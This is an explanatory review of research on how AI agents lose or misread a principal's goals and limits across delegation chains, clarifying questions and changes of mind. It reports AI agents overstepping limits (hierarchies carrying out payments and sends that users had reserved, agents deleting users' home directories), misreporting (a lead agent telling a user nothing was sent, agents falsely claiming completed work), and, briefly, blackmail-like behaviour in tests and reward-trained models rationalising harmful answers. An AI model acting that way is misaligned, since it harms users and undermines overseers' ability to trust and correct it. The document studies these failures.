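Researchers can test whether rewards caused a behaviour by giving the model more of the same training. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic had accidentally rewarded behaviour like blackmail. If it had, further training with rewards should have made the problem worse, but the models improved. The researchers concluded that safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations, hadn't covered situations where the model acts on its own. The model therefore relied on expectations from the text it was first trained on, probably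 including science fiction. In one test, it also behaved worse when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude.

Asking a model about its goal can reveal a simple misunderstanding. After the 2% of conflicting examples, Baines and colleagues' charter model still knew the charter and still said that it preferred rules to profit. But it abandoned the charter more often as following it became more expensive, which suggests a competing motive. If it had only been applying the rules badly, the price of the crew should have made little difference. A more direct test would be to ask the model which crew the charter selects and compare that with the crew it hires.

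Changing a model's beliefs can also distinguish between motives that lead to the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to reward-seeking. If a model's instructions stay the same but its behaviour changes to match whatever it believes will score well, it is probably pursuing the score.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The original gpt-oss-20b went from answering 8% of them to 82% in 60 training steps. Models trained on the constitution had reached 60% by then, and roughly matched the original after 120 steps. In 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models gave written reasons why the rules didn't apply, for example that a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with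 34% for the original model.

Before that training, the constitution-trained models had refused nearly all of these requests, so they had interpreted the rule as covering them. Reminding them of the constitution afterwards didn't bring the refusals back, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The reward seems to have changed how they interpreted the rule, or at least how they justified breaking it, since a model's written reasoning may not be the real cause of its answer. Researchers could check by giving the rule and the request to copies of the model from before and after the training, and asking only whether the rule applies. If both answer yes, the trained copy still interprets the rule as covering the request but has stopped following it. If only the earlier copy answers yes, the reward has changed how the model interprets the rule.

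## What happens to a goal passed along a chain of agents

The organiser's agent hands the search for rooms to a sub-agent, which may hand the phone calls to another. Only the first agent has read her request. How much of her goal reaches the last agent depends on whether the losses at each handoff simply add up or shift the goal in a particular direction.

### Losses that add up

The simplest assumption is that every handoff loses the same fraction ε of whatever is left, at random, and that nothing restores it. After k handoffs, the share lost is

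$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^k$$

At a loss of 3% per handoff, five handoffs lose 14% and 50 lose 78%. Even a 14% loss can matter, because a principal often needs all her requirements met. If the organiser has ten requirements and each has a 3% chance of disappearing at every handoff, the chance that all ten reach the fifth agent is only 22%.

This model treats a missing requirement as a blank, but in practice an agent that hasn't learned what "quiet" means will assume a meaning that depends on its prior.

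### Drift towards what the agents expect

Researchers developed a model called iterated learning to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) describes the model's main result, which Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007. All the learners have the same prior and the same view of how likely each message is under each hypothesis. Each learner uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each hypothesis, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and produces a message for the next learner. However the chain begins, later learners' beliefs come to match the prior.

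Suppose that "quiet" could mean either "no noise", to which every agent gives a prior of 0.8, or "private", to which every agent gives 0.2. Each message points to the goal its sender holds 90% of the time. The organiser wants privacy. If her message points to privacy, the first agent's probability for it is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = 0.692$$

and if it points to no noise, the probability is 0.027. The chance that the first agent settles on privacy is therefore 0.9 × 0.692 + 0.1 × 0.027, or about 63%. An agent that learns from a sender who wants no noise has a 9.4% chance of settling on privacy by mistake. Applying these two figures at each handoff gives the chance that the agent after k handoffs holds the right goal:

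$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.532^k$$

The table also shows what happens if the organiser wants the more usual goal, and if each agent always picks the goal it thinks is most likely.

| Handoffs | She wants privacy, agents pick at random by probability | She wants no noise, agents pick at random by probability | Either goal, agents pick the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 91% | 90% |
| 2 | 43% | 86% | 82% |
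| 5 | 23% | 81% | 66% |
| Very many | 20% | 80% | 50% |

Agents with shared expectations preserve an ordinary goal as they pass it along, but they gradually lose an unusual one. An unusual goal takes more bits to convey even to a single receiver, and by the end of a long chain almost none of it remains.

Agents that always pick the most likely goal would instead follow each message, given these numbers, so the prior has no effect and the errors accumulate until the result is no better than a coin toss. But if the prior for privacy were 0.05 instead of 0.2, even a message pointing to privacy would raise its probability only to 0.32. Every agent would then choose no noise as the goal, and the organiser's goal would be lost at the first handoff. This happens whenever the prior odds against a goal are greater than the odds that the message is right, which are 9 to 1 here.

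Zhu and Griffiths found this kind of drift in GPT-4. In one test, they gave it the results of ten coin flips, asked what proportion of heads to expect from the same coin, and used its answer to generate the next ten flips in the chain. The chains began with coins that came up heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. After 12 steps, most had moved close to 0% or 100%, as similar chains of people do. In other tests, on subjects such as lifespans and film takings, the chains took between 2 and 11 steps to settle. Little of the starting information remained, though the chains passed along estimates rather than goals, and GPT-4 is an old model.

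Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, had two small language models write text, trained fresh copies on it, and repeated this for ten generations. Here too, rare words and constructions vanished before common ones. The match between the form of sentences and their meaning at first became more regular, then broke down. Keeping the 70% of passages from which another model could best recover the meaning prevented the breakdown, whereas keeping a random 70% did not. So drift isn't inevitable if each step includes a test of whether the message still serves its purpose.

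### Passing on doubts as well as conclusions

The agents in the two-goal example lose information partly because each one turns its probabilities into a single goal. If the first agent told the next that there was a 0.692 probability that the organiser wanted privacy, and the next repeated this exactly, later handoffs would lose nothing more.

Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, build on an earlier proof that if each learner passes on its full beliefs and the next starts from them, the last learner knows as much as a single learner who has seen all the evidence. They then simulated learners who could pass on only a limited number of bits. Each learner saw one new example and tried to estimate how often each of three outcomes occurred.

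With less than about 7 bits per handoff, later learners did worse than the first. Between about 7.5 and 10 bits, they typically got worse, recovered and then stopped improving. Above 10 bits, they kept improving almost as fast as with perfect communication. After 20 generations, a chain that passed on two or three bits did worse than one that passed on none. A learner that receives a confident but distorted belief needs a lot of evidence to overturn it, so it may be better off starting from scratch.

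These thresholds apply only to that task, but Prystawski and colleagues also extend Fano's inequality to relate what any chain can know to how much its members can communicate. Each of their learners saw new evidence about what it was trying to learn, an advantage that sub-agents usually lack. A sub-agent that searches for rooms learns about the rooms but not about the organiser. If the first agent is unsure what she meant but writes "low noise", the sub-agent won't discover that doubt by searching.

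### Notes written from other notes

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured what real AI agents lose when they pass on short notes. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the agent must discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. An agent scores up to five points in each life. The starting situation changes every time, so a successor can use the rules but not a list of moves. All six models tested averaged at least 4.6 points with a 300-character summary of the rules and at most 2.2 with no note. So the rules fit in a short note, and the models can act on them.

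Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents. Each agent in the chain played one life and left a note of up to 300 characters. Every model did worse in the chain, where the eighth agent did only about as well as the single agent had in its third or fourth life. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its full history was lost when agents passed on only notes.

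Two further experiments separated the causes. The table shows the results for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where its chain lost most.

| What each new agent starts with | What the note's writer can see | Average score in lives 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The record of every earlier life | No note | 4.29 |
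| Its own memory, as one agent plays all eight lives | No note | 4.24 |

Changing the agent did not lower the score. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered it by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82, which is 70% of the total loss. Writing notes from the full record recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also worse at summarising a full record.

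Choosing the worst worlds for each model probably exaggerates these gains, because some chains will have done badly in those worlds by chance. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points it had lost, or about 61%, and the notes were no longer than before.

Liu also tried telling writers to revise the note they had inherited, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, but this made little difference. Allowing 1,500 characters instead of 300 raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the hard worlds from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because writers could include observations they didn't yet understand. The loss was almost zero in worlds the model could work out within two lives, but when a rule takes several lives to discover, the clues are lost before any writer sees them together.

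A correct fact in GPT-6.1 Sol's notes carried over from one life to the next 89% of the time, and a missing fact appeared in the next note 14% of the time. If those rates applied equally to every fact, the notes would eventually contain about 56% of the facts, close to the 50% they reached. If lost facts were never rediscovered, a fact in the first note would have a 44% chance of surviving until the eighth.

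Liu's agents could rediscover a lost rule by playing, but with an instructed goal this may not be possible. The organiser's sub-agents can't rediscover her wish for privacy by ringing venues. However, she has put her main requirements into words, so her first agent can copy them into the handoff without needing several attempts to discover them, though it may fail to do so.

### Finishing the task and ignoring its limits

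Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MASDRIFT*, tested whether teams of agents respect limits that a user has stated. In one of their 600 office tasks, the user asks the agents to check pending payments to suppliers and prepare a batch for her approval, but to pay nothing until she approves it. The agents have the tools both to prepare the batch and to pay it. On average, a task has about four required steps and three actions that the user has reserved for her approval. Nobody tries to trick the agents.

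The researchers gave the tasks to single agents, to networks of peers that could hand work to one another, and to hierarchies in which supervisors divided the work among the agents below them. The figures are averages over five models.

| Arrangement | Tasks with every required step completed | Tasks with a reserved action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Two equal agents | 87.0% | 0.8% |
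| Eight equal agents | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| One level of supervisors, two workers | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels, four workers | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels, eight workers | 98.6% | 19.8% |

The deepest hierarchies finished nearly everything, but they did something the user had reserved in a fifth of the tasks.

Xu and colleagues attribute the violations to restatement, since supervisors rewrite the request before it reaches an agent that can act on it. They had a language model check whether each handoff preserved the user's restriction. The share of runs that lost the restriction didn't grow steadily with depth. The first handoff accounted for 88% of the losses, and for 72% even with three levels of supervisors. In their account, the first rewrite causes most of the losses, and a deeper hierarchy adds more agents that can act without knowing the limits.

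Their figures suggest that lost or weakened restrictions explain only some of the violations. With three levels, teams of Qwen3.7 Plus carried out reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the checking model found a lost or weakened restriction in only 1.3%. For the four models other than GPT-5.6 Sol, the checking model found no lost restriction in at least 85% of the violating runs at this depth. It missed about a sixth of the losses that people found in a separate sample, which is too few to explain the difference. Most of these workers seem to have received the restriction and acted anyway, either because they misinterpreted it or because they did not adopt it.

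Deeper hierarchies also make more tool calls, about 15 per task with one level of supervisors and 69 with three. By the formula for independent losses, the extra calls alone would raise the rate of violations from 2.7% to about 12% if each call were as risky as before. Xu and colleagues also gave single agents and hierarchies different instructions, which may explain part of the difference between them. They told single agents that they were responsible for staying within what the user had asked for, but told workers in hierarchies to complete their assignments "end-to-end" using all relevant tools.

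### A supervisor that omits the limit

The best evidence that handoffs can cause violations comes from teams that mixed two models. When GPT-5.6 Sol led a hierarchy, it weakened or lost the restriction in almost half of the runs, yet all-Sol hierarchies carried out reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks. When Xu and colleagues kept Sol in charge but used the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano for all the agents below it, the rate rose to 24.9%, compared with 9.4% for Nano on its own.

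As a worker, Sol apparently expected payments and outgoing messages to need approval even if the handoff didn't say so. Nano's prior often didn't supply that missing restriction. As in iterated learning, agents' expectations can protect a usual restriction just as they wear away an unusual goal. But a principal who tested Sol alone would see its good behaviour and not its poor handoffs.

In one run by a mixed team, a school had asked a clinic for a child's immunisation record, and the user wanted a nurse to review the record before anyone sent it. The lead agent told the two supervisors below it not to send anything. One of them then passed an empty message to its two workers, and each worked out the task from what remained and sent the record. The other supervisor passed on the restriction, and its worker stopped at a draft. The lead agent then told the user that nobody had sent anything.

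### A deleted home directory

Xu and colleagues introduce their work with an incident from July 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of the files in the investor Matt Shumer's Mac home directory during a cleanup task in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A sub-agent reviewing the work misread HOME, a variable that holds the location of a user's files, and ran a command to delete everything there. Shumer stopped the command partway through.

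Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said such deletions happened most often when users had given the model full access without automatic review or a sandbox to limit the files it could reach (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model tried to make HOME refer to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory, which he called "an honest mistake".

Xu and colleagues treat the incident as a case where delegation lost the user's limits. Sottiaux's explanation sounds more like a mistake in carrying out the task. An agent that meant to delete a temporary folder may have understood its limits, and could have made the same mistake without any delegation. A similar report fits Xu and colleagues' argument better, because the handoff itself was faulty. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the developer Joey Kudish said that the model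 finished his task and then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. An agent gave a sub-agent a wrong or incomplete file path, and the sub-agent started deleting files from his home directory.

How often agents overstep also varies between models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. It also found that the later GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions. But a sandbox that limited the agents to the project folder would have protected the home directory in both incidents, however the agents interpreted their instructions.

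### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

A successor may receive its predecessor's whole history instead of a note. That worked well in Liu's experiment, but a successor can also learn the wrong goal from a history. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit for a simulated investment fund, while stakeholders and others sent messages pressing them to favour companies with low emissions. GPT-4o-mini gradually began to favour those companies. Newer models kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps.

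The researchers then had the newer models take over after 30 steps of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash now adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Versions that reasoned before answering resisted better, but some identified the right goal without fully returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

In a longer test, the instructions were to reduce emissions first and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini handled the first phase and ten steps of the second before a newer model took over. Most successors identified profit as the new goal and put new money into profitable companies, but they didn't sell the low-emission shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected this within ten steps.

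These successors could still read the original instructions, so they hadn't lost the goal through a bad summary. Several gave too little weight to those instructions and too much to the 30 or more steps in which another agent had acted differently. Clearer instructions helped in some cases. GPT-5-mini held to the goal consistently only when its instructions stated that the whole budget, including shares it already owned, had to serve the goal.

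The full record helped Liu's agents because it showed how the world responded to actions, which doesn't depend on who acted. A predecessor's choices are much weaker evidence of what the principal wants, because the predecessor may have misunderstood her. Menon and colleagues used only one drifting run for the first takeover test, the models they tested are well behind today's, and results in a simulated emergency room varied, so it isn't clear how common the problem is now.

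### Going back to the original request

A chain can avoid repeated rewriting if every agent, or something that checks the agents, can consult the principal's original message. In the two-goal example, an agent that reads the organiser's own message has the same chance of settling on privacy no matter how many agents came before it: 63% if it picks a goal at random, weighted by probability, or 90% if it picks the most likely goal.

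Xu and colleagues tested this idea against an alternative. In one version, a separate agent read the user's request and wrote a rule for each tool, stating whether agents could use it now, only after approval or not at all. The system then compared every action with those rules, whatever the handoffs contained. In the other version, each agent passed the rules on to the next and could tighten but never loosen them.

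As agents pass a restriction along, it can disappear or come to forbid more than it originally did. With Sol leading Nano, checking against the original request cut violations from 12.5% of tasks to 2.0%, while completion fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. Passing the rules along the chain eliminated violations, but completion fell to 57.9% because agents that couldn't foresee what later work would require kept forbidding necessary steps. These figures are averages over hierarchies and networks of equals.

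Checking against the original request reduced violations for all six combinations of models, though only from 7.2% to 5.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the remaining violations occurred because the test automatically approved any action that the check referred to the user. When the researchers recalculated the results as if the user had refused every time, violations fell to 0.1% or less. Completion fell by a further 5.8 percentage points for teams of Sol and by about 1 point or less for the others.

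The check still depends on interpretation, since an agent has to read the request and write the rules. The agent did this well, but the users in these tasks had clearly stated what they were reserving. No check can recover a limit that the organiser never mentioned, and the original request becomes a poor guide if she later changes her mind. The investment experiment also showed that agents can follow their predecessor even when they have the original instructions. Checking the actions separately is therefore safer than relying on each agent to reread the request.

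In these experiments, agents usually passed the task along intact, but its restrictions often failed to control what they did. This is probably because a missing step leaves the work visibly unfinished, so an agent or supervisor may notice and fix it. Work can look finished without a restriction, and may even be easier to finish. A link to the original request is therefore more useful for restrictions than for the task itself. If the handoff "Find rooms, capacity 40, max £2,000, low noise" also included the organiser's own sentence, the sub-agent could at least see that she had used the word "quiet".

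## How much questions and corrections recover

A sub-agent that sees the organiser's word "quiet" still has to guess what she meant unless somebody asks her. In theory, a principal who can recognise success can correct a receiver that misunderstands her, and a receiver that detects its own uncertainty has a reason to ask. Researchers have tested this in practice by removing information from tasks and measuring how much of the lost performance agents recover when they can ask questions.

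### The same tasks with and without questions

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could complete and removed one or two pieces of information from each, such as the desired result, a limit or the data source. Agents attempted the incomplete tasks with and without the ability to question a simulated user, a language model that knew the original instructions. The table gives the results for 100 tasks that involve choosing and using the right software tools. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in three attempts.

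| Model | Full instructions | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Questions recovered between 43% and 67% of what each model had lost. The true share may be higher, because Pu and colleagues chose only tasks that the first three models had already passed, and those models would probably score a little under 100% if they attempted them again. The size of the initial drop also depends on how tasks were selected, since half of the incomplete tasks were ones that agents had consistently failed in trials.

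On software repairs, the benefit depended on whether the model asked questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its score rose from 69% to 91%, slightly higher than with full instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs, and its score stayed at 79%, well below the 96% it had reached with full instructions.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, found a similar pattern in older models. When they required Claude Sonnet 4 to ask questions about incomplete descriptions, it solved 89% as many software problems as it did with complete ones. When they only told it that it could ask if anything was unclear, it asked no questions for 44% of the incomplete descriptions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly they encouraged it.

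### Noticing what is missing

Real tasks often have several gaps, some of which appear only once the work has begun. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) puts three to five gaps in each of 300 database and software tasks. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". An agent has to resolve every gap to pass, and the simulated human answers a question only if it is about one of these gaps.

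Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90.7% of the database tasks with full information but only 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. It asked about 61% of the gaps, and just over half of its questions were on target. GPT-5.4 asked about 23% of the gaps, and its pass rate fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. On the software tasks, no model passed more than 9.4%. An agent needs to find all the gaps, and one with an independent 61% chance of noticing each would find all four in a typical task only 14% of the time.

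More careful reading at the start wouldn't have solved this. With only the task description and no access to the database, Opus 4.6 asked about just 11% of the gaps. An organiser's agent may likewise not realise it needs to know whether her guests will drink alcohol until it sees a venue's booking form.

Missing rules are especially hard to notice, because an agent can finish a task without realizing there was a rule, while it can hardly start without a goal. Huang and colleagues found that every run completed without the constraints broke them. They also estimated how much questions could help. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the estimate assumes that an agent that asked would then have done as well as it did with full instructions. With the goal missing, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6%, compared with 76.5% for full instructions. With the constraints missing, it would rise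 only from 0% to 3.2%, which implies that agents asked in roughly 4% of those runs.

The software around a model also affects how often it asks. Huang and colleagues ran the same five models in four harnesses, programs that manage a model's context and tools. Agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs in one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three.

Training can improve how well models ask questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a model with 32 billion parameters for asking about information that was actually missing and for avoiding unnecessary questions. It asked better questions and passed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between database and software tasks. *CLEAT* (2026) describes another agent trained to ask questions. It asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions, and across both vague and clear instructions it correctly decided whether to ask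 84% of the time.

### Requests in people's own words

The most recent evidence comes from *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web tasks. A language model rewrote each task as users of different ages, incomes and levels of expertise might phrase it. On average, the tested models met 69% of the requirements with the original wording and 44% with the rewritten wording. Every model lost between 28% and 45% of its score.

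The agents asked fewer than one question for every four runs, and only 24% of their 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. But more questions might not have helped much. Neither requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question nor showing it the user's profile was enough to recover the loss. In 60% of the runs that lost points, the agent acted on what the user had said and still got a requirement wrong.

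Agents sometimes lost points for doing what the user asked. In 11% of the runs that lost points, the user had asked the agent to stop before a final step, such as sending an offer, but the scoring still required that step. Scores could also overstate how well an agent had served the user. When agents met every original requirement, users who had rephrased the task gave the top rating 63% of the time, compared with 84% when the agent had received the original wording.

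### When the answer arrives

An answer helps less once the agent has built on a wrong guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by supplying the missing information at fixed points in a task, whether or not the agent had asked. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts at short tool-use tasks.

| When the information arrived | The goal was missing | The source of the data was missing |
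|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that doesn't know the goal can waste nearly all its work, while one that only lacks the data's location can look around and still do something useful. The pattern varies with the task. In software repairs, learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%, perhaps because code is easy to rewrite. These samples are small, and the first column's results for late answers come from only 18 combinations of task and model.

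When Gulati and colleagues let models choose when to ask on simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through and Claude's came 50% of the way through, which is late for a question about the goal. Some gaps appear only during the work, so a sensible agent would confirm the goal at the start and ask about other details as they come up.

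### When the user changes her mind

A principal may also correct her own request. Suppose the organiser asks for a room for 40 with a stage, later decides that she doesn't need the stage, and then raises the number to 50. The agent has to act on the corrected request, which is for a room for 50, with or without a stage.

In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, maths and database queries, into conversations by adding plausible details that the user later replaced and requirements that she withdrew. They included a withdrawn requirement only if following it would change whether the answer counted as correct. Across 627 tasks, the mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the amount of outdated information grew.

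The conversations also grew longer, from 13 turns to 37 on average, but length explains little of the effect. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.778 when it received the final request in one message, 0.734 in a long conversation where nothing changed, and 0.469 in conversations of the same length with changes.

One remedy is to keep a list of current requirements. After each message, a tracker removes whatever the user has replaced or withdrawn, along with any conclusions based on it, and gives the agent the updated list. This raised Qwen3.5-122B's mean score from 0.367 to 0.467 on conversations of medium difficulty. With a perfectly accurate list, the model scored 0.549, still far below 0.778, so old requirements can lower the score even when the agent has an accurate list of the current ones.

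In a rerun, a plain recap of the conversation did about as well as the full tracker, so the list itself may not be what helped. A user can also provide the recap herself. In a test where agents used tools in simulated delivery and travel services, the average score was 0.697 when users never changed their minds, 0.594 when they did, and 0.720 when they did and then restated the final request. The share of tasks done perfectly was 19% in all three cases, so restating the request improved only partly successful work. After several changes of mind, the organiser might do even better to write out her final requirements and start a new conversation.

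### Misread requests and false reports

So far, the users in these experiments have been simulated. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied what real users say goes wrong. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 accounts of agents handling delegated work in ways users didn't expect. They left out cases where an agent lacked the ability to do the task.

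In 13.0% of these accounts, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. In another 11.5% it had departed from an agreed or expected plan, and in 7.5% it had done work outside the task. Some of these agents may have misread the request, while others understood it and did something else. Users can't easily tell which happened.

A further 17.3% of the accounts concerned inaccurate reports, most often about what the agent had done. One agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user found one unchanged. These percentages show what people complain about on Reddit, not how often agents fail. When 73 experienced users read descriptions of the same kinds of failure, the kinds they had experienced most differed from those mentioned most on Reddit.

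False reports matter because correction depends on knowing the result. If a share q of jobs goes wrong, and the principal notices and corrects a share d of those, the share that stays wrong is

$$q(1-d)$$

Suppose 20% of the organiser's bookings are wrong. If she visits the venues and notices nine mistakes out of ten, only 2% stay wrong. If she relies on the agent's reports, which reveal only half the mistakes, 10% stay wrong. About one in nine of the bookings she believes to be right would then be wrong. She can clear up a misread request by talking to the agent, but she has no reason to do so if a false report hides the mistake.

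The 73 users Mittal and colleagues studied expected the most serious kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice. They considered false reports of completed work both serious and hard to notice. Many were imagining failures they hadn't experienced, and those who had experienced a failure tended to find it less serious and easier to spot. The users' main response to false reports was to check the work themselves. After an agent exceeded its task, one user began reviewing the actual changes to their files before accepting them, instead of trusting the agent's summary.

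In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024), Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues argue that users need to be able to verify both what an agent has understood and what it has done. An organiser could ask an agent to describe the room it plans to book, which would expose a misreading before the agent books the room. To verify the booking afterwards, she would need evidence from another source, such as the venue's confirmation.

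### When a default is better than a question

Every question takes time and interrupts the principal. Pu and colleagues examined this by varying what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When they said the user was too busy for minor questions, it asked 124 questions over 300 runs and gained 16.7 percentage points in partial credit. When they said nothing about the user's availability, it asked 186 and gained 23.3. When they said the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 additional questions added about 0.11 points each, and the next 80 added only 0.03 each.

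Some questions don't help because the principal can't answer them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that a user wouldn't know. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first, then asked about the behaviour the user wanted. It obtained nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder, with about four questions per task compared with Qwen's six.

The earlier rule for when to ask assumed that the answer would settle the matter. If it does so only with probability a, asking is worthwhile when

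$$P(\text{wrong goal}) \times \text{loss} \times a > \text{cost of asking}$$

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the organiser wants privacy rather than silence, and that she would lose 8 points from a mistake and 1 from being asked a question. If she is sure to know the answer, asking prevents an average loss of 1.6 points. If there is an even chance that she hasn't decided, it prevents an average loss of only 0.8, which is less than the point she loses by being asked, so the agent should book the library without asking. If it can reserve the library provisionally and cancel for free, a mistake does less harm and there is even less reason to ask.

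A default therefore works best when most people would want the same thing, or when a mistake is easy to see and undo. Opus 4.5 passed 91.7% of Pu and colleagues' tool-use tasks that lacked only background knowledge, and being able to ask questions didn't raise its score. A default is much riskier for a payment or a deletion. Reddit users complained more often about agents taking serious steps without asking than about unnecessary questions. Mittal and colleagues' participants considered unnecessary questions one of the least serious failures.

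### Where checking is enough

The evidence for checking is strongest for work that the principal can easily inspect and have redone, such as code with good tests. Even then, the agent must ask about the right things or the principal must spot the fault. The experiments probably make asking look easier than it is, because most simulated users had the complete instructions and answered at once.

Real users often work out what they want by seeing a first attempt. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers had reworded a question after reading an AI agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final question contained information missing from the first, such as a time period, a technical term or how they wanted the answer presented. Asking the researchers to clarify at the start might not have produced a term they had yet to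 learn.

However, a principal who checks only a report's citations can miss what the report leaves out. When Wen and colleagues removed such details from other research questions, the agents' reports covered less of what the original questions required, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. Judging whether a report covers what it should is harder than checking citations, especially for someone who requested it because she didn't know the subject.

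Checking is least reliable for limits that the principal never stated, because she would have to look for damage she hadn't thought to forbid. She may also find it too late, for example after the agent has paid a deposit that she can't get back.
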